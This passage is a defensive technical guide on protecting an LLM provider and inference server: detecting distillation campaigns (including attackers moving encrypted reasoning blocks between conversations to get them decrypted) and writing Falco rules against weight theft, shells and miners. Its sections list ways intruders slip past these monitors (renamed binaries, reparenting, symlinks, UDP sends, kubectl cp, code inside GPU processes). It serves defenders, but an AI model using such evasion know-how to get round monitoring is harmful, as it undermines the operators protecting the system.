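Some attacks leave a much clearer trace. OpenAI sends its models' hidden reasoning to the customer's program as an encrypted block, and the program returns the block with the next request. CyberScoop reports that the July attackers copied blocks from one conversation into another and asked the model to decrypt them. A provider could record which conversation produced each block and look for blocks that appear in a different one. Legitimate software has little reason to move them, except perhaps when a user copies a conversation to continue it in two directions. OpenAI now ties the reasoning in its GPT-6.2 models to the history of the conversation, so this signal is mostly useful for older models.

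Anthropic lists "behavioral fingerprinting", classifiers that recognise copying, and tools that find coordinated accounts, but describes them only in general terms. OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI screens each request, combines request and account signals to find campaigns, and acts against the whole network of accounts when it confirms a violation.

Wrongly linking accounts does more harm when a provider acts against a whole network. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares an office address with C, a program that follows every link will group all three, even though C may be innocent. Resellers make this worse because they mix traffic from unrelated customers, some of whom may not know that their seller broke the rules.

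### The signals in the joint advisory

The advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends several signals that need no prompt text. Each also fits some honest customers:

| Signal | Why copiers produce it | Honest customers who produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage far above what the subscription costs | A team shares one flat-rate account | A programmer who leaves coding agents running overnight |
| Maximum use as soon as the account opens | The copier wants answers before the provider closes the account | A company that moves a finished product from another provider |
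| Traffic as heavy as a large company's, from a small customer | Programs send the requests | A startup with a sudden success |
| Related activity at several providers | The copier spreads requests so that no provider has the full picture | A company that compares models before buying |

The first signal is the ratio between what an account's answers would cost at the ordinary price per token and the price of its subscription. If a $200 subscription produces answers that would cost $6,000, the ratio is 30. One person can reach a high ratio but is unlikely to type for 24 hours a day, so the hours of use help to separate a shared account from an enthusiast's. A copier can easily avoid the second signal by starting slowly, though the fake account yields little during that time.

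Sharing records between providers would fill the largest gap. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies' software switches automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. The first provider sees traffic stop and the second sees it begin a moment later, but only someone with both sets of records can match the two. The advisory adds that some intermediaries remove the details that identify a user, which leaves little to match in either provider's log. OpenAI and Anthropic both share technical indicators with other AI companies, but the more customer data they exchange, the harder that is to justify to honest customers.

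### Why most flagged accounts may be honest

Because copiers are rare, even a detector with a low error rate can flag mostly honest customers. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to copiers, and its detector flags 95% of copiers and 1% of honest accounts. It flags 950 copiers and 9,990 honest customers, so only 8.7% of the flagged accounts belong to copiers.

| Honest accounts flagged | Copiers caught | Honest customers flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are copiers |
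|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.3% | 950 | 2,997 | 24% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90% |

The second row uses the 0.3% false alarm rate from the June detector's tests, and three out of four alarms would still be false. Repeating the test flags more honest accounts. If an honest account has a 0.3% chance of a false alarm each week, and the weeks are independent, it has a 14% chance of at least one in a year.

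Spending ten minutes reviewing each of the 10,940 accounts by hand would take about 1,800 hours, or a week's work for 46 people. A second automatic check takes less staff time. If it has the same error rates as the first check and its mistakes are unrelated, it reduces the list to about 900 copiers and 100 honest accounts. However, the mistakes are usually related. A laboratory that sends 50,000 mathematics questions to test a model may trip checks on volume, repeated wording and subject matter, all for the same innocent reason.

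Looking at groups of linked accounts helps more. Among 100 linked but honest accounts, the provider would expect about one to be flagged. If it finds 60, chance is not a plausible explanation, though a class of students working on the same assignment might be.

The fictional company has a much easier problem. With one copier among its 200 customers, the same detector would probably flag the copier and about two honest customers, and someone can call all three in a morning.

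Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the share of its decisions that turned out to be wrong, and the advisory gives no error rates for its signals. If OpenAI acted on 10,000 accounts in a week, which is within the range it reports, and was right about 98% of them, 200 honest customers would lose access or features that week. The true figure could be much higher or lower. The number of closed accounts therefore shows how much OpenAI does about copying but gives little indication of how accurate its decisions are.

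### Honest work that looks like copying

Copying a model differs from some honest work only in how the answers are later used, which a usage log doesn't record. Toner (2026) explained in testimony to a US Senate committee that the companies treated the February campaigns as a breach of contract because their purpose was to train competing models.

The Frontier Model Forum also notes that each copying method on its list has legitimate uses. Researchers ask a strong model to grade a weaker one's answers and explain the grades. Companies generate artificial training data for their own small models, and teachers ask for every step of a solution. Providers even approve some distillation. OpenAI offers its business customers tools for it, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Resale can be legitimate too. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model passes on its customers'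 questions all day, as Moonshot's relay did.

Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, an essay by a developer of the open Olmo models, argues that the abuse lies in the means of access, such as false identities and tricks for extracting hidden reasoning, rather than in distillation itself. It says that most startups and smaller research groups have very likely distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent, and that providers rarely enforced the terms that forbid it. The Olmo models learned partly from closed models. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

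That suggests enforcement should depend on the type of evidence. Forged identities, stolen cards and moved reasoning blocks have few innocent explanations, so a provider can close accounts that show them. If the only evidence is the prompts themselves, it should ask the customer first. A rival with a genuine account could then copy the model for somewhat longer, but the provider would know who the rival was and could enforce the contract, which it can't do against 5,000 fake identities.

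### Reading customers' prompts

The prompt is the most informative field in the log and also the most private, since prompts contain medical questions, unpublished code and sometimes passwords. Relaying makes the privacy problem worse. Moonshot allegedly passed Kimi users' questions to Claude, and those users had never chosen to use Anthropic.

Identifying the people behind accounts raises a separate privacy concern. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* repeats a reader's remark that the company was in effect announcing it can unmask its users fairly easily. A provider can hold the same kinds of records on honest customers.

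A provider can limit how much customer text it reads. The June detector needs only embeddings, so the fictional company's gateway could calculate them, update the customer's score and discard the text. But an embedding can still reveal a lot about the prompt, and a reviewer who has only a score can't tell a hospital from a copier. A reasonable compromise is to keep the text for a short time, let a few named employees open it only after an alarm, and log each time they do. If a customer's contract forbids storing prompts, the company would have only token counts, addresses and timing, which are enough to notice most stolen keys but not a careful copier.

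Liu and colleagues recommend human review before enforcement and a clear way to appeal. If the fictional company suspects a hospital, it can lower the hospital's rate limit and call the same day, before deciding whether to close the account. If it closes the account first and the suspicion is wrong, the hospital's software stops working while someone reads the appeal.

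## How Falco turns system calls into alerts

Falco monitors the inference server for activity the gateway can't record, such as a new shell or an unexpected outgoing connection. It sends an alert when a system call matches one of its rules, but doesn't stop the action.

Sysdig created Falco in 2016, according to InfoQ (2024). The project joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which also hosts Kubernetes, in October 2018. It reached the "graduated" level, the highest of the foundation's three, on February 29, 2024 (CNCF, *Falco*). CNCF reviews a project's governance, security practices and users before graduation, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the software catches.

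Sysdig has a commercial interest in Falco because its paid product, Sysdig Secure, shares Falco's architecture and rule language, according to *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026). Falco also has maintainers and contributors from Amazon Web Services, IBM and Red Hat. Sysdig (2026) reports more than 200 million downloads, but this is a poor guide to the number of users because a growing cluster downloads Falco again for each new machine.

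### From the kernel to the ring buffer

Suppose an intruder exploits a flaw in vLLM to run code inside one of the fictional company's vLLM processes. That code starts the command shell `bash` by calling `clone` and then `execve`.

The Linux kernel has tracepoints, fixed places in its code where other software can attach a function. Falco uses a driver to attach to two of them, one that runs whenever a system call begins and one that runs whenever a system call returns. The driver can be a kernel module or the modern eBPF probe. The kernel module becomes part of the kernel, so it has to match the kernel version, and a bug in it can crash the machine. The modern eBPF probe uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel. The kernel checks each program before loading it and rejects any that might run forever or read memory it shouldn't. Falco loads the probe at startup,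 so it needs no separate installation.

When `execve` returns, the driver writes an event. According to Falco's *Kernel Events*, every event begins with a header that gives the time in nanoseconds, the calling thread's ID, the event's length and type, and the number of parameters. These fields total 26 bytes. The parameters follow, and for `execve` they include the program's path, its arguments, the parent process's ID and the names of the process's cgroups.

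The driver writes the event to a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory that Falco reads from. When the driver reaches the end of the block, it returns to the beginning and overwrites events that Falco has already read. Falco keeps a separate buffer for each CPU, though the modern probe can use one buffer for several CPUs.

The driver doesn't check any rules. According to Falco's troubleshooting guide, work inside the kernel delays the program that made the call, and the kernel has only that call's raw arguments, which are hard to connect with other events. The intruder's `bash` is therefore already running when Falco reads the event.

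### Rebuilding the context

Next, the libscap library takes events out of the buffers. It also checks at startup that the driver is compatible with the rest of Falco. A second library, libsinsp, mirrors the state of the operating system, as Douglas (2025) of Sysdig puts it, using tables of processes, open files and network connections that it updates as events arrive.

The tables are necessary because system calls refer to most things by number. When a program opens a weight file, the kernel returns a number, say 7, and the program then reads from 7. The `read` event doesn't contain the file's name, but libsinsp can look up which file 7 refers to in that process, so a rule can test the name.

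For the intruder's shell, libsinsp puts together this information:

| Information | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Program and command line | `bash` | The `execve` event |
| Parent program | `python3`, which runs vLLM | The process table, using the parent's ID from the event |
| Container | `vllm` | The container's ID in the cgroup name, which Falco matches with records from the container software |
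| User | `root` | The user ID in the event and a list of user accounts |

Some alerts used to lack the container's name because a container's first processes could start before Falco had the container's details. Since version 0.41, according to Falco's release notes, a plugin has listened for the signal that the container software sends when it creates a container, well before the container starts.

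To keep the tables correct, Falco has to collect more kinds of system call than the rules mention. In the troubleshooting guide's example, a single test rule about starting programs needs two calls, `execve` and `execveat`, and Falco adds 16 others, such as `clone`, `setuid` and `chdir`.

### One rule, line by line

People write Falco rules in YAML, a text format for settings. This one is adapted from an example in Falco's documentation:

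```yaml
- list: shells
  items: [bash, sh, ksh, zsh]

- macro: in_container
  condition: container.id != host

- rule: Shell in a container
  desc: Someone started a command shell inside a container
  condition: >
    evt.type in (execve, execveat) and in_container
    and proc.name in (shells)
  exceptions:
    - name: startup_script
      fields: proc.cmdline
      comps: in
      values: ["sh /opt/start-vllm.sh"]
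  output: >
    Shell in a container (user=%user.name container=%container.name
    shell=%proc.name parent=%proc.pname command=%proc.cmdline)
  priority: WARNING
```

The condition is true or false for each event. A list is a named set of values, and a macro is a named piece of a condition. Several rules can reuse the same list or macro. The macro here is true for any process in a container, because Falco uses the container ID `host` for processes outside one.

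An exception removes a case that the owner knows to be harmless. The company's vLLM container starts with a shell script, which would otherwise cause an alert at every restart. Falco turns the exception into an extra clause, so the full condition is:

evt.type in (execve, execveat) and container.id != host and proc.name in (bash, sh, ksh, zsh) and not proc.cmdline in ("sh /opt/start-vllm.sh")

Falco replaces each field with a percent sign by its value. The intruder's shell produces this alert:

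`09:14:07.215338104: Warning Shell in a container (user=root container=vllm shell=bash parent=python3 command=bash)`

The priority is one of eight levels, from Emergency down to Debug. The owner can set a minimum level below which Falco ignores rules, and other programs can use the priority to decide what to do, but it doesn't affect whether the condition matches. By default, Falco reports only the first matching rule for each event, so a broad rule near the top of the file can hide a more specific one below it.

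A condition tests one event at a time, so the owner can't write a rule for a process that opened the weight files and then connected to an outside address. The rule for the connection can test the process's name, parents and container, which libsinsp supplies, but not which files the process has read and closed.

Mistakes in rules can be hard to notice. Until version 0.44, Falco ignored unknown keys, so someone who typed `exeptions` would get an alert at every restart without being told why. Falco now rejects such a file. The same version introduced `anyof` and `allof`, which compare a field with several values at once. The condition `proc.name != anyof (sshd, sudo, su)` is true for every program, including the three listed, because each name differs from at least one of the others. To exclude all three, the rule's owner has to write `!= allof`.

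Even some of Falco's default rules have failed silently. According to its release notes, version 0.44 fixed two rules that were meant to detect attacks on Linux's `sudo` and Polkit programs but did not fire. Both rules checked the user ID, which changes when one of these programs starts with root's permissions, so they now check the login ID, which stays the same. The notes also mention fields for Kubernetes health checks that worked only with Docker and had been "silently broken" for more than six years on the container software that most clusters now use.

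A company should therefore test each rule by performing the action it is meant to detect. Falco's event generator can do this automatically, for example by opening a password file and reporting whether the expected alert appeared.

### What happens after an alert

Falco can write alerts to a log or send them over HTTP. A companion program, Falcosidekick, forwards them to chat channels, on-call systems and log databases.

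To act on alerts automatically, the owner needs another program, such as Falco Talon, which is now officially part of the Falco project (Douglas, 2024). In Talon's rules, the owner lists Falco rule names or a priority such as `>=Critical`, along with the actions to take. These actions can include shutting down a Kubernetes workload or isolating a pod with a network policy (CNCF, *Managing threat intelligence in Falco*, 2024).

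Speed matters most when someone is copying the weights. If Talon isolates the vLLM pod ten seconds after the thief starts sending, the thief has 1.25 GB of the company's 140 GB at 1 Gbit/s (less than 1%), or 12.5 GB at 10 Gbit/s (9%). If a person reads the alert 20 minutes later, the thief already has all the weights at either speed. However, whether a new Kubernetes network policy cuts connections that are already open depends on the network plugin, so the company has to test this too.

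If Talon automatically shuts down the vLLM pod on a false alarm, all 200 customers lose service until a new pod has loaded the weights. The company could let Talon block the pod's outgoing connections to outside addresses, which vLLM doesn't need, and leave the shutdown to a person.

Talon always acts after the system call has finished. To block an action, a tool has to run inside the kernel while the kernel is still deciding whether to allow it. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes BPFENCE, a research tool that works this way and can base a decision on earlier events. In the paper's benchmark, a check on opening a file took about 240 nanoseconds, 70% of which was spent working out the file's path. A wrong blocking rule breaks the program immediately, whereas a wrong Falco rule only sends a useless alert.

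A process that calls `execve` doesn't wait for Falco, but Falco's rule engine can help block an action when another program waits for the engine's result. Prempti, a plugin that the project released in 2026, sends the actions of AI coding agents to the engine. According to Falco's announcement, a separate interceptor then tells the agent whether the action is allowed, denied or needs the user's approval.

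### Logs as a second source of events

Plugins can feed Falco's rule engine events that don't come from the kernel. O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Data Sources* divides Falco's sources into system calls and plugins. There are plugins for Kubernetes audit logs (which record requests to control the cluster), cloud providers' audit logs and Bitcoin transactions.

With plugins, Falco can detect some attacks that leave no trace on the inference server. If a thief downloads the weights from cloud storage with a stolen credential, the only record is in the storage provider's log. Falco can read that log and send an alert when anyone except the vLLM service downloads a weight file. This works only if the provider records downloads, which Amazon doesn't do by default. Cloud logs also often arrive several minutes late, so the alert may come after the download has finished, which takes two minutes at 10 Gbit/s.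 Brucato's rule for impossible requests to Bedrock also depends on a cloud log.

The Kubernetes audit log helps explain an alert from the kernel. When an engineer opens a shell in the vLLM container to fix a problem, the shell rule fires just as it does for an intruder. But the engineer's request went through Kubernetes, so the audit log records who made it, while the intruder's shell has no such entry. A Falco rule applies to a single source, so a person or a log system has to compare the two.

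### Changes in recent versions

Falco's blog listed version 0.45.2, which contains mainly security updates, on November 24, 2026. Version 0.45.0 added a way for rule conditions to search for raw bytes and a way to check whether Falco has reloaded its settings.

Version 0.42, released on October 22, 2025 according to Falco's *Changelog*, can record system calls to a file. The owner chooses which rules start a recording. According to CNCF's *Falco Links Real-Time Detection with Forensic-Level Analysis in the Cloud Native Stack* (2025), an investigator can open the file in Stratoshark, a relative of the network analysis program Wireshark. After an alert about a shell, the recording can include the commands that followed the one in the alert. The recording begins only when the rule fires, so it doesn't show how the intruder got in. Recordings can also fill a disk, especially if an intruder triggers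 the rule repeatedly, so version 0.44 lets the owner cap the size of each file.

Falco 0.44, released in May 2026, removed the legacy eBPF probe, an older driver. Users of that probe have to switch to the modern probe, or to the kernel module if their kernel is too old. This version won't start if its settings still refer to the old probe, and it doesn't work with the drivers from 0.43, so a careless upgrade can leave a machine without monitoring. The release also removed support for gVisor, which isolates containers by handling their system calls outside the host kernel.

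The same version also made process lookups faster. Falco builds its process table at startup and repairs it after losing events. It used to do both by reading text files that the kernel generates for each process under `/proc`. The modern probe can now fetch the same data directly from the kernel, so Falco starts more quickly on busy machines and recovers from lost events with less work.

Falco 0.44 also fixed a bug on clusters with a particular new version of containerd, the software that runs containers. Falco's container plugin could fail and repeatedly crash Falco. An owner who looked only at alerts would have seen none, just as on a day without an attack, so the company also needs an alert for when Falco stops running.

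### Lost events

If Falco reads events more slowly than the driver writes them, the ring buffer fills up and the driver discards new events. Falco can't detect a shell whose `execve` event the driver discarded. Losing a `clone` or `openat` event also affects later events, which then refer to a process or file that isn't in Falco's tables.

Falco reads the driver's count of lost events every second. The operator can configure it to ignore the losses, log them, send an alert or shut down. Versions before 0.15 did not report losses, so a local user could overload Falco without anyone knowing that it had missed events (CVE-2019-8339).

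The bottleneck is usually Falco's main event stream, which runs on one thread. The thread has to process events in order because a `read` makes sense only after the `openat` before it. The troubleshooting guide includes sample figures from a 96-CPU machine that sent Falco about 93,500 events a second and lost none, which gave the thread an average of about 11 microseconds per event. The guide also mentions a 128-CPU machine with more than 164,000 events a second per CPU. If every CPU was that busy, the thread had less than 50 nanoseconds per event. The project has proposed a multithreaded design, but version 0.44 did not yet include it.

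The guide offers some rough thresholds from users, with a warning to take them with a grain of salt:

| Events per second per CPU | What to expect |
|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | Usually no problem |
| Below 1,500 | Should be no problem |
| Above 3,000 | Falco may have difficulty keeping up |

A larger buffer helps with short bursts. An 8 MB buffer holds about 80,000 events of 100 bytes each. If Falco stops reading, the buffer fills in almost a minute at 1,500 events a second, but in only 50 milliseconds at 1.6 million a second. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) independently tested Sysdig's own capture tool, which is closely related to Falco. The tool lost most of the events from a program that generated them at the higher rate, even with the largest possible buffer. Enlarging the buffer also slowed the test program by about a third.

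The company's vLLM server should be far below these limits, because it starts few programs and opens few files once the model is running. An intruder who can run code there could still deliberately flood Falco with events. An alert about lost events on a normally quiet server therefore deserves the same attention as an alert about a shell.

### Calls that Falco doesn't collect

By default, Falco collects the calls that its enabled rules need and those it uses to maintain its tables, but ignores some very frequent ones, including `read` and `write`. The owner can turn these on with the `base_syscalls.all` setting, but this can overload the single thread because a web server may make thousands of these calls for every program it starts.

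Without events for the system calls that transfer data, Falco can report that a process opened a weight file and connected to an outside address, but not that 140 GB left the machine. The company needs a network monitor to measure that. Turning on `read` would not fully reveal how much of a file a process has read, because a program can map the file with `mmap` and then read it without further system calls.

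Falco's *Modern eBPF probe is ready to shine* explains that rules can test the parameters of some system calls, but for others Falco reports only that they took place. Falco 0.44 added full support for one more call, `keyctl`, which programs use to manage keys stored in the kernel.

Some kernel interfaces let programs use files and the network without making the usual system calls, so hooks on those calls miss these operations. In response, Sysdig (2025) announced that Falco would observe them through Kernel Runtime Security Instrumentation, a kernel feature that runs eBPF programs at the points where the kernel makes security decisions. Sysdig planned the release for the week of April 28, 2025.

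### CPU time

In the sample figures from the 96-CPU machine, the driver's function at the start of a system call took 194 nanoseconds on average and the one at the end took 205, adding about 0.4 microseconds to every call. The functions ran for all of the machine's 934 billion system calls, although the number of events that reached Falco was only 5% of that.

If the event rate was steady, the counts cover about six days, and the driver used about 0.75% of the machine's CPU time. The main thread can use at most one more CPU, which is about 1% of a 96-CPU machine but 12.5% of an 8-CPU machine. This is only a sample, and it seems to repeat one total for two different functions by mistake. Newer versions should use less CPU time, because Falco 0.42 began removing the events for the start of a system call.

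Independent measurements of Falco itself are scarce. *eBPF-PATROL* (2025) describes a different eBPF-based security tool that slowed a standard CPU test by 1.8%. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) compared several ways of recording what programs do, and only eBPF fully met its criteria for efficiency, visibility and safety. This result supports Falco's use of eBPF but doesn't show how much Falco slows a system.

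The driver's overhead hardly matters for the company. Each decoding step takes at least 22 milliseconds, mostly on the GPUs, so even if vLLM made a thousand system calls per step, the driver would add only 0.4 milliseconds, or about 2%.

### False alarms

Falco 0.40 came with about 100 default rules, in groups such as shells, sensitive files and outgoing connections. They have to suit all kinds of Linux machines, so some will fire on legitimate activity.

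*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) gives an independent test on machines that run AI agents, with attacks aimed at the agents' own saved state. The researchers ran 55 attacks and 60 ordinary sessions past several detectors:

| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks flagged | Ordinary sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falco | Events that match a rule | 43 of 55 (78%) | 21 of 60 (35%) |
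| AIDE | Files that have changed | 52 of 55 (95%) | 32 of 60 (53%) |
| STIDE | Unusual sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 (100%) | 58 of 60 (97%) |

Falco had the fewest false alarms of the three but also missed the most attacks. If Talon had shut down every session that Falco flagged, it would have interrupted a third of the legitimate work.

Intrusions are hard to detect on a machine that runs agents, because agents edit files and run commands all day, much as an intruder would. vLLM does the same few things for months, so the company can write narrow rules for its server that would be useless on an agent's machine. An alert from one of these rules is much more likely to indicate a real intrusion.

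## Falco rules for an inference server, and what they miss

A default Falco installation would raise several alerts if an intruder took over the fictional company's server, but none of its rules covers GPUs or weight files. The company has to write those rules itself, and it needs other tools to detect some attacks.

### What a default installation covers

The Falco project labels each rule by maturity. In July 2025, Falco listed 25 "stable" rules, 31 "incubating", 30 "sandbox" and 4 "deprecated". According to Falco's *Default Rules*, only the stable ones load by default. These six are the most useful on a vLLM server:

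| Stable rule | Priority | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Drop and execute new binary in container | Critical | A program runs that wasn't in the container's image |
| Fileless execution via memfd_create | Critical | A program runs from memory instead of from a file |
| Redirect STDOUT/STDIN to Network Connection in Container | Notice | A process ties its input or output to a network connection, as many reverse shells do |
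| Run shell untrusted | Notice | A program on a protected list starts a shell |
| Terminal shell in container | Notice | Someone opens a shell with a terminal, for example through Kubernetes |
| Contact K8S API Server From Container | Notice | An unlisted container connects to the Kubernetes control service |

"Run shell untrusted" fires only if the shell's parent is on the protected list, so the company should check whether vLLM's Python is there and add it if not. If the company's on-call system forwards only warnings and above, it won't forward an alert about a reverse shell, which has a lower priority.

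All the cryptominer rules are in the sandbox group, so a default installation doesn't load them. One looks for addresses such as `stratum+tcp` on a program's command line. Stratum is the protocol miners use to get work from a mining pool. The Falco project warns that this kind of matching "can generally be bypassed quite easily", and a miner can do so by reading the pool's address from a settings file. Falco 0.44 added a rule that matches the names of known miners, but it wouldn't match the miners in the 2025 Ray campaign, because the attackers had given them the names of Linux components.

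A third rule checks for connections to known mining pools. It is disabled by default because Falco has to look up the pools' domain names, and those lookups could set off other security tools. An older Falco definition also ignores private addresses, so a miner that sends its traffic through a relay inside the company's network would not match.

The rule "Drop and execute new binary in container" detects miners better than any of these. It checks the kernel's record of where the program file came from, which doesn't change when the intruder renames the miner or encrypts its traffic.

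Owners who want the other groups can install them with Helm, a package manager for Kubernetes. The command in Falco's documentation specifies version 3 of the stable rules, but Falco 0.44 came with version 5.1, so owners should update the version numbers. The command also loads the owner's own rules before the standard ones. The owner's file should come last, because a rule can only use macros that Falco has already read.

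### Definitions for the company's rules

Many published rules test a field called `evt.dir`, which used to distinguish the start of a system call from its return. Since version 0.42, according to Falco, a rule with `evt.dir=<` still works but produces a warning, while one with `evt.dir=>` matches nothing. The project plans to remove the field, after which Falco will refuse to load rules that use it. The company's rules don't use the field.

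Old copies of Falco's macros are a trap for the same reason. The copy in the documentation of OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform, tests `evt.dir` and recognises a new program only by `execve`, so a program started with `execveat` gets past it. The rules below use the current macros, `spawned_process`, `open_read` and `open_write`. They also need these definitions:

```yaml
- macro: in_vllm
  condition: container.image.repository = registry.example.com/vllm

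- macro: after_startup
  condition: container.duration > 1800000000000

- list: startup_programs
  items: [/usr/bin/python3.12, /usr/bin/dash]

- list: gpu_tools
  items: [/usr/bin/dcgm-exporter, /usr/bin/nvidia-persistenced]

- list: allowed_networks
  items: ['"127.0.0.0/8"']
```

The long number is 30 minutes in nanoseconds, which gives vLLM time to load the weights. The company should measure a real startup and set the shortest limit that works, because an intruder has more freedom during startup. An intruder who can crash vLLM gets a new 30 minutes each time Kubernetes restarts the container, so repeated restarts should trigger a separate alert.

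### A program that vLLM starts

Once vLLM has loaded the model, it has little reason to start other programs. Falco's incubating rules include a similar one for databases, which fires when a database server starts anything except itself. The condition for vLLM is:

```
spawned_process and in_vllm
and proc.pexepath = /usr/bin/python3.12
and (after_startup or not proc.exepath in (startup_programs))
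```

`proc.pexepath` is the path of the parent process's executable. The rule allows vLLM's Python process to start more Python processes during startup and nothing afterward, so it matches an intruder's first shell or download tool. An engineer who opens a shell through Kubernetes doesn't trigger it, because that shell isn't a child of vLLM.

False alarms will mostly come from Python libraries that run helper programs, such as `ldconfig`, to find other libraries. The company can add the helper programs it observes to the startup list.

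An intruder can also hide the parent by having the hijacked process start a child that starts a grandchild and then exits. Linux then makes the container's first process the grandchild's new parent. If that first process is the shell script that launched vLLM, the condition no longer matches. The company can fix this by launching vLLM with `exec` at the end of the script, which replaces the shell with vLLM's Python process.

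### A program from outside the image

Container software usually keeps the image's files in read-only layers and puts everything written later in a top layer. "Drop and execute new binary in container" fires when a program runs from a file in that top layer. The company can use this rule unchanged on every container on the machine. An engineer who installs and runs a debugging tool in a running container will trigger it, and the Falco project recommends deploying a new container instead of changing a running one.

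The rule doesn't cover mounted volumes, which are not part of the layers. An intruder who saves a miner on the same volume as the weights avoids it. One extra condition covers that:

```
spawned_process and in_vllm
and proc.exepath startswith anyof ("/models/", "/tmp/", "/dev/shm/")
```

The intruder can still run programs that came with the image, and a typical image contains many. Castelli (2026), in *Runtime Enforcer 0.11 Release*, counts 504 executables in an nginx web server image, of which a container usually runs only a few. On a vLLM server, Python is the most useful of these programs to an intruder, and the company can't remove it. A mining program written in Python is just a text file to the kernel, so neither condition matches when the image's own Python runs it.

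### An unlisted program that opens a GPU

A program that wants to use an Nvidia GPU first opens device files such as `/dev/nvidia0` and `/dev/nvidiactl`. Falco has a sandbox rule for containers that open disk devices, but none for GPUs. The company's version is:

```
(open_read or open_write) and fd.name startswith /dev/nvidia
and not proc.exepath in (gpu_tools)
and not (in_vllm and proc.exepath = /usr/bin/python3.12
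         and not after_startup)
```

The condition applies to the whole machine, so it also matches a miner in another container or outside all containers. It allows the monitoring tools at any time and vLLM's Python during startup.

The first version of the list will almost certainly be too short, because Kubernetes and the Nvidia Container Toolkit have helper programs that open GPUs too. vLLM or one of its libraries might also reopen a device to read the GPU's temperature or free memory. An intruder could save a miner as `/usr/bin/dcgm-exporter` inside the vLLM container to match the list, but that file would be in the top layer, so it would trigger the rule for programs outside the image.

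A more serious gap involves the four GPU processes that vLLM already runs. They opened their GPU devices during startup, so an intruder's code running inside one of them can use the GPU without opening them again.

### Weight files opened by another program, or too late

Falco's stable rules include "Read sensitive file trusted after startup", which assumes that a server reads its password files when it starts and never again. The same reasoning works for weights. vLLM usually loads them from files that end in `.safetensors`:

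```
open_read and fd.name endswith .safetensors
and not (in_vllm and proc.exepath = /usr/bin/python3.12
         and not after_startup)
```

Matching the end of the file name works better than matching the directory, because the same file has different paths inside and outside the container. The condition therefore also covers a second container where a thief has mounted the weights.

Backups, integrity checks and scheduled model updates will all trigger the rule, as will vLLM if the company lets it load adapters (small add-on models) while it is running.

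Falco checks the path a program asked for, so a rule that looks for weight file paths misses a thief who opens a weight file through a link called `notes.txt`. Falco's stable rules include two for links to sensitive files, and the company can add its weight files to those rules' lists. An intruder inside a GPU process doesn't need the files, since the weights are already in GPU memory.

### Connections to unlisted addresses

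Falco had a general rule for outgoing connections to addresses that the owner hadn't approved, but deprecated it because of the noise on ordinary machines. With Falco 0.44, the project moved its old network rules to an archive, according to Falco. On a vLLM server such a rule is practical, because the gateway opens the connections and vLLM only accepts them:

```
evt.type = connect and in_vllm
and (fd.typechar = 4 or fd.typechar = 6)
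and not fd.snet in (allowed_networks)
```

The type characters select IPv4 and IPv6 connections. The only permitted range is the machine's own internal address, which vLLM's processes may use to communicate with each other. They may also use the pod's address, in which case the company would add that range.

The condition matches a reverse shell, a download, a connection to a mining pool and most attempts to send out the weights. By default, vLLM reports usage statistics to its developers, and it may contact the Hugging Face model library when it starts. Both will cause alerts until the company turns them off, which it should do anyway if the pod needs no outside connections.

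The condition doesn't match a program that sends data over UDP by calling `sendto` without `connect`. A network policy can block traffic sent either way. When a policy silently drops the packets, Falco may still report the attempt, because the program has already made the call. That alert would be valuable, since it would mean that somebody was trying to reach the outside network.

### Files copied through Kubernetes

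`kubectl cp` copies files out of a container without opening a network connection from it. Kubernetes runs `tar` inside the container and sends the output through the cluster's control plane. A thief with a stolen Kubernetes credential can take the weights this way and avoid both the connection rule and any network policy on the pod. According to Falco, the incubating rule for this, "Exfiltrating Artifacts via Kubernetes Control Plane", fires when a `tar` that came from outside the container and has no terminal opens a file for reading. It ignores the system files that `tar` opens for its own use. Engineers who copy logs this way will trigger the rule, so they should have another way to read them.

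The rule depends on `tar`, so it misses a thief who runs `cat` through Kubernetes and saves the output. Only the weights rule matches that. If the company logs requests to Kubernetes, the log will show which credential made them.

### A rule for the container escape

None of the six rules covers NVIDIAScape, in which a tampered image gets Nvidia's helper program to load the attacker's code as root on the host. In *gpu-sentinel*, the blogger lucavauda rebuilt this kind of attack on a laptop without a GPU and wrote three Falco rules for it. One matches the cause, a program that descends from the container launcher `runc` and has `LD_PRELOAD` in its environment, a setting that makes Linux load extra code into a program before it starts. The other two match the attacker's library file and the secret file that the test attack read.

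The rule for the cause still works if the attacker changes the files, but the other two may not. It could fire on harmless images, since some AI images use `LD_PRELOAD` to load a faster memory allocator. Installing Nvidia's fix is better than using any of the three rules, because the attacker's code is already running as root by the time Falco reports it.

### Testing the rules

Falco's event generator can run a whole suite of tests, for which the company writes the steps and the expected rules in YAML, according to Falco. The company should run the suite on a copy of the vLLM container on a test machine:

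| Action in the test container | Rule that should fire |
|---|---|
| Python runs `/bin/true`, a program that does nothing | Program that vLLM started |
| A shell runs a new copy of `/bin/true` | Program from outside the image |
| `cat` opens an empty file called `/dev/nvidia-test` | Unlisted program opened a GPU |
| `cat` opens an empty file called `test.safetensors` | Weight files |
| Python connects to a machine that the company owns outside the cluster | Unlisted connection |
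| An engineer copies an empty file out with `kubectl cp` | Files copied through Kubernetes |

In a test container less than 30 minutes old, the last five actions should cause alerts immediately. So should the first, because `/bin/true` isn't on the startup list. If Python starts a second Python instead, there should be no alert until the container is 30 minutes old. The suite needs both versions of that test.

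The company should also change Falco's `rule_matching` setting from `first` to `all` before testing. If Python runs the new copy of `/bin/true`, the event matches two rules, and by default Falco reports only the earlier one. The company can use the reload check in Falco 0.45 to confirm that a changed rule is active before testing it.

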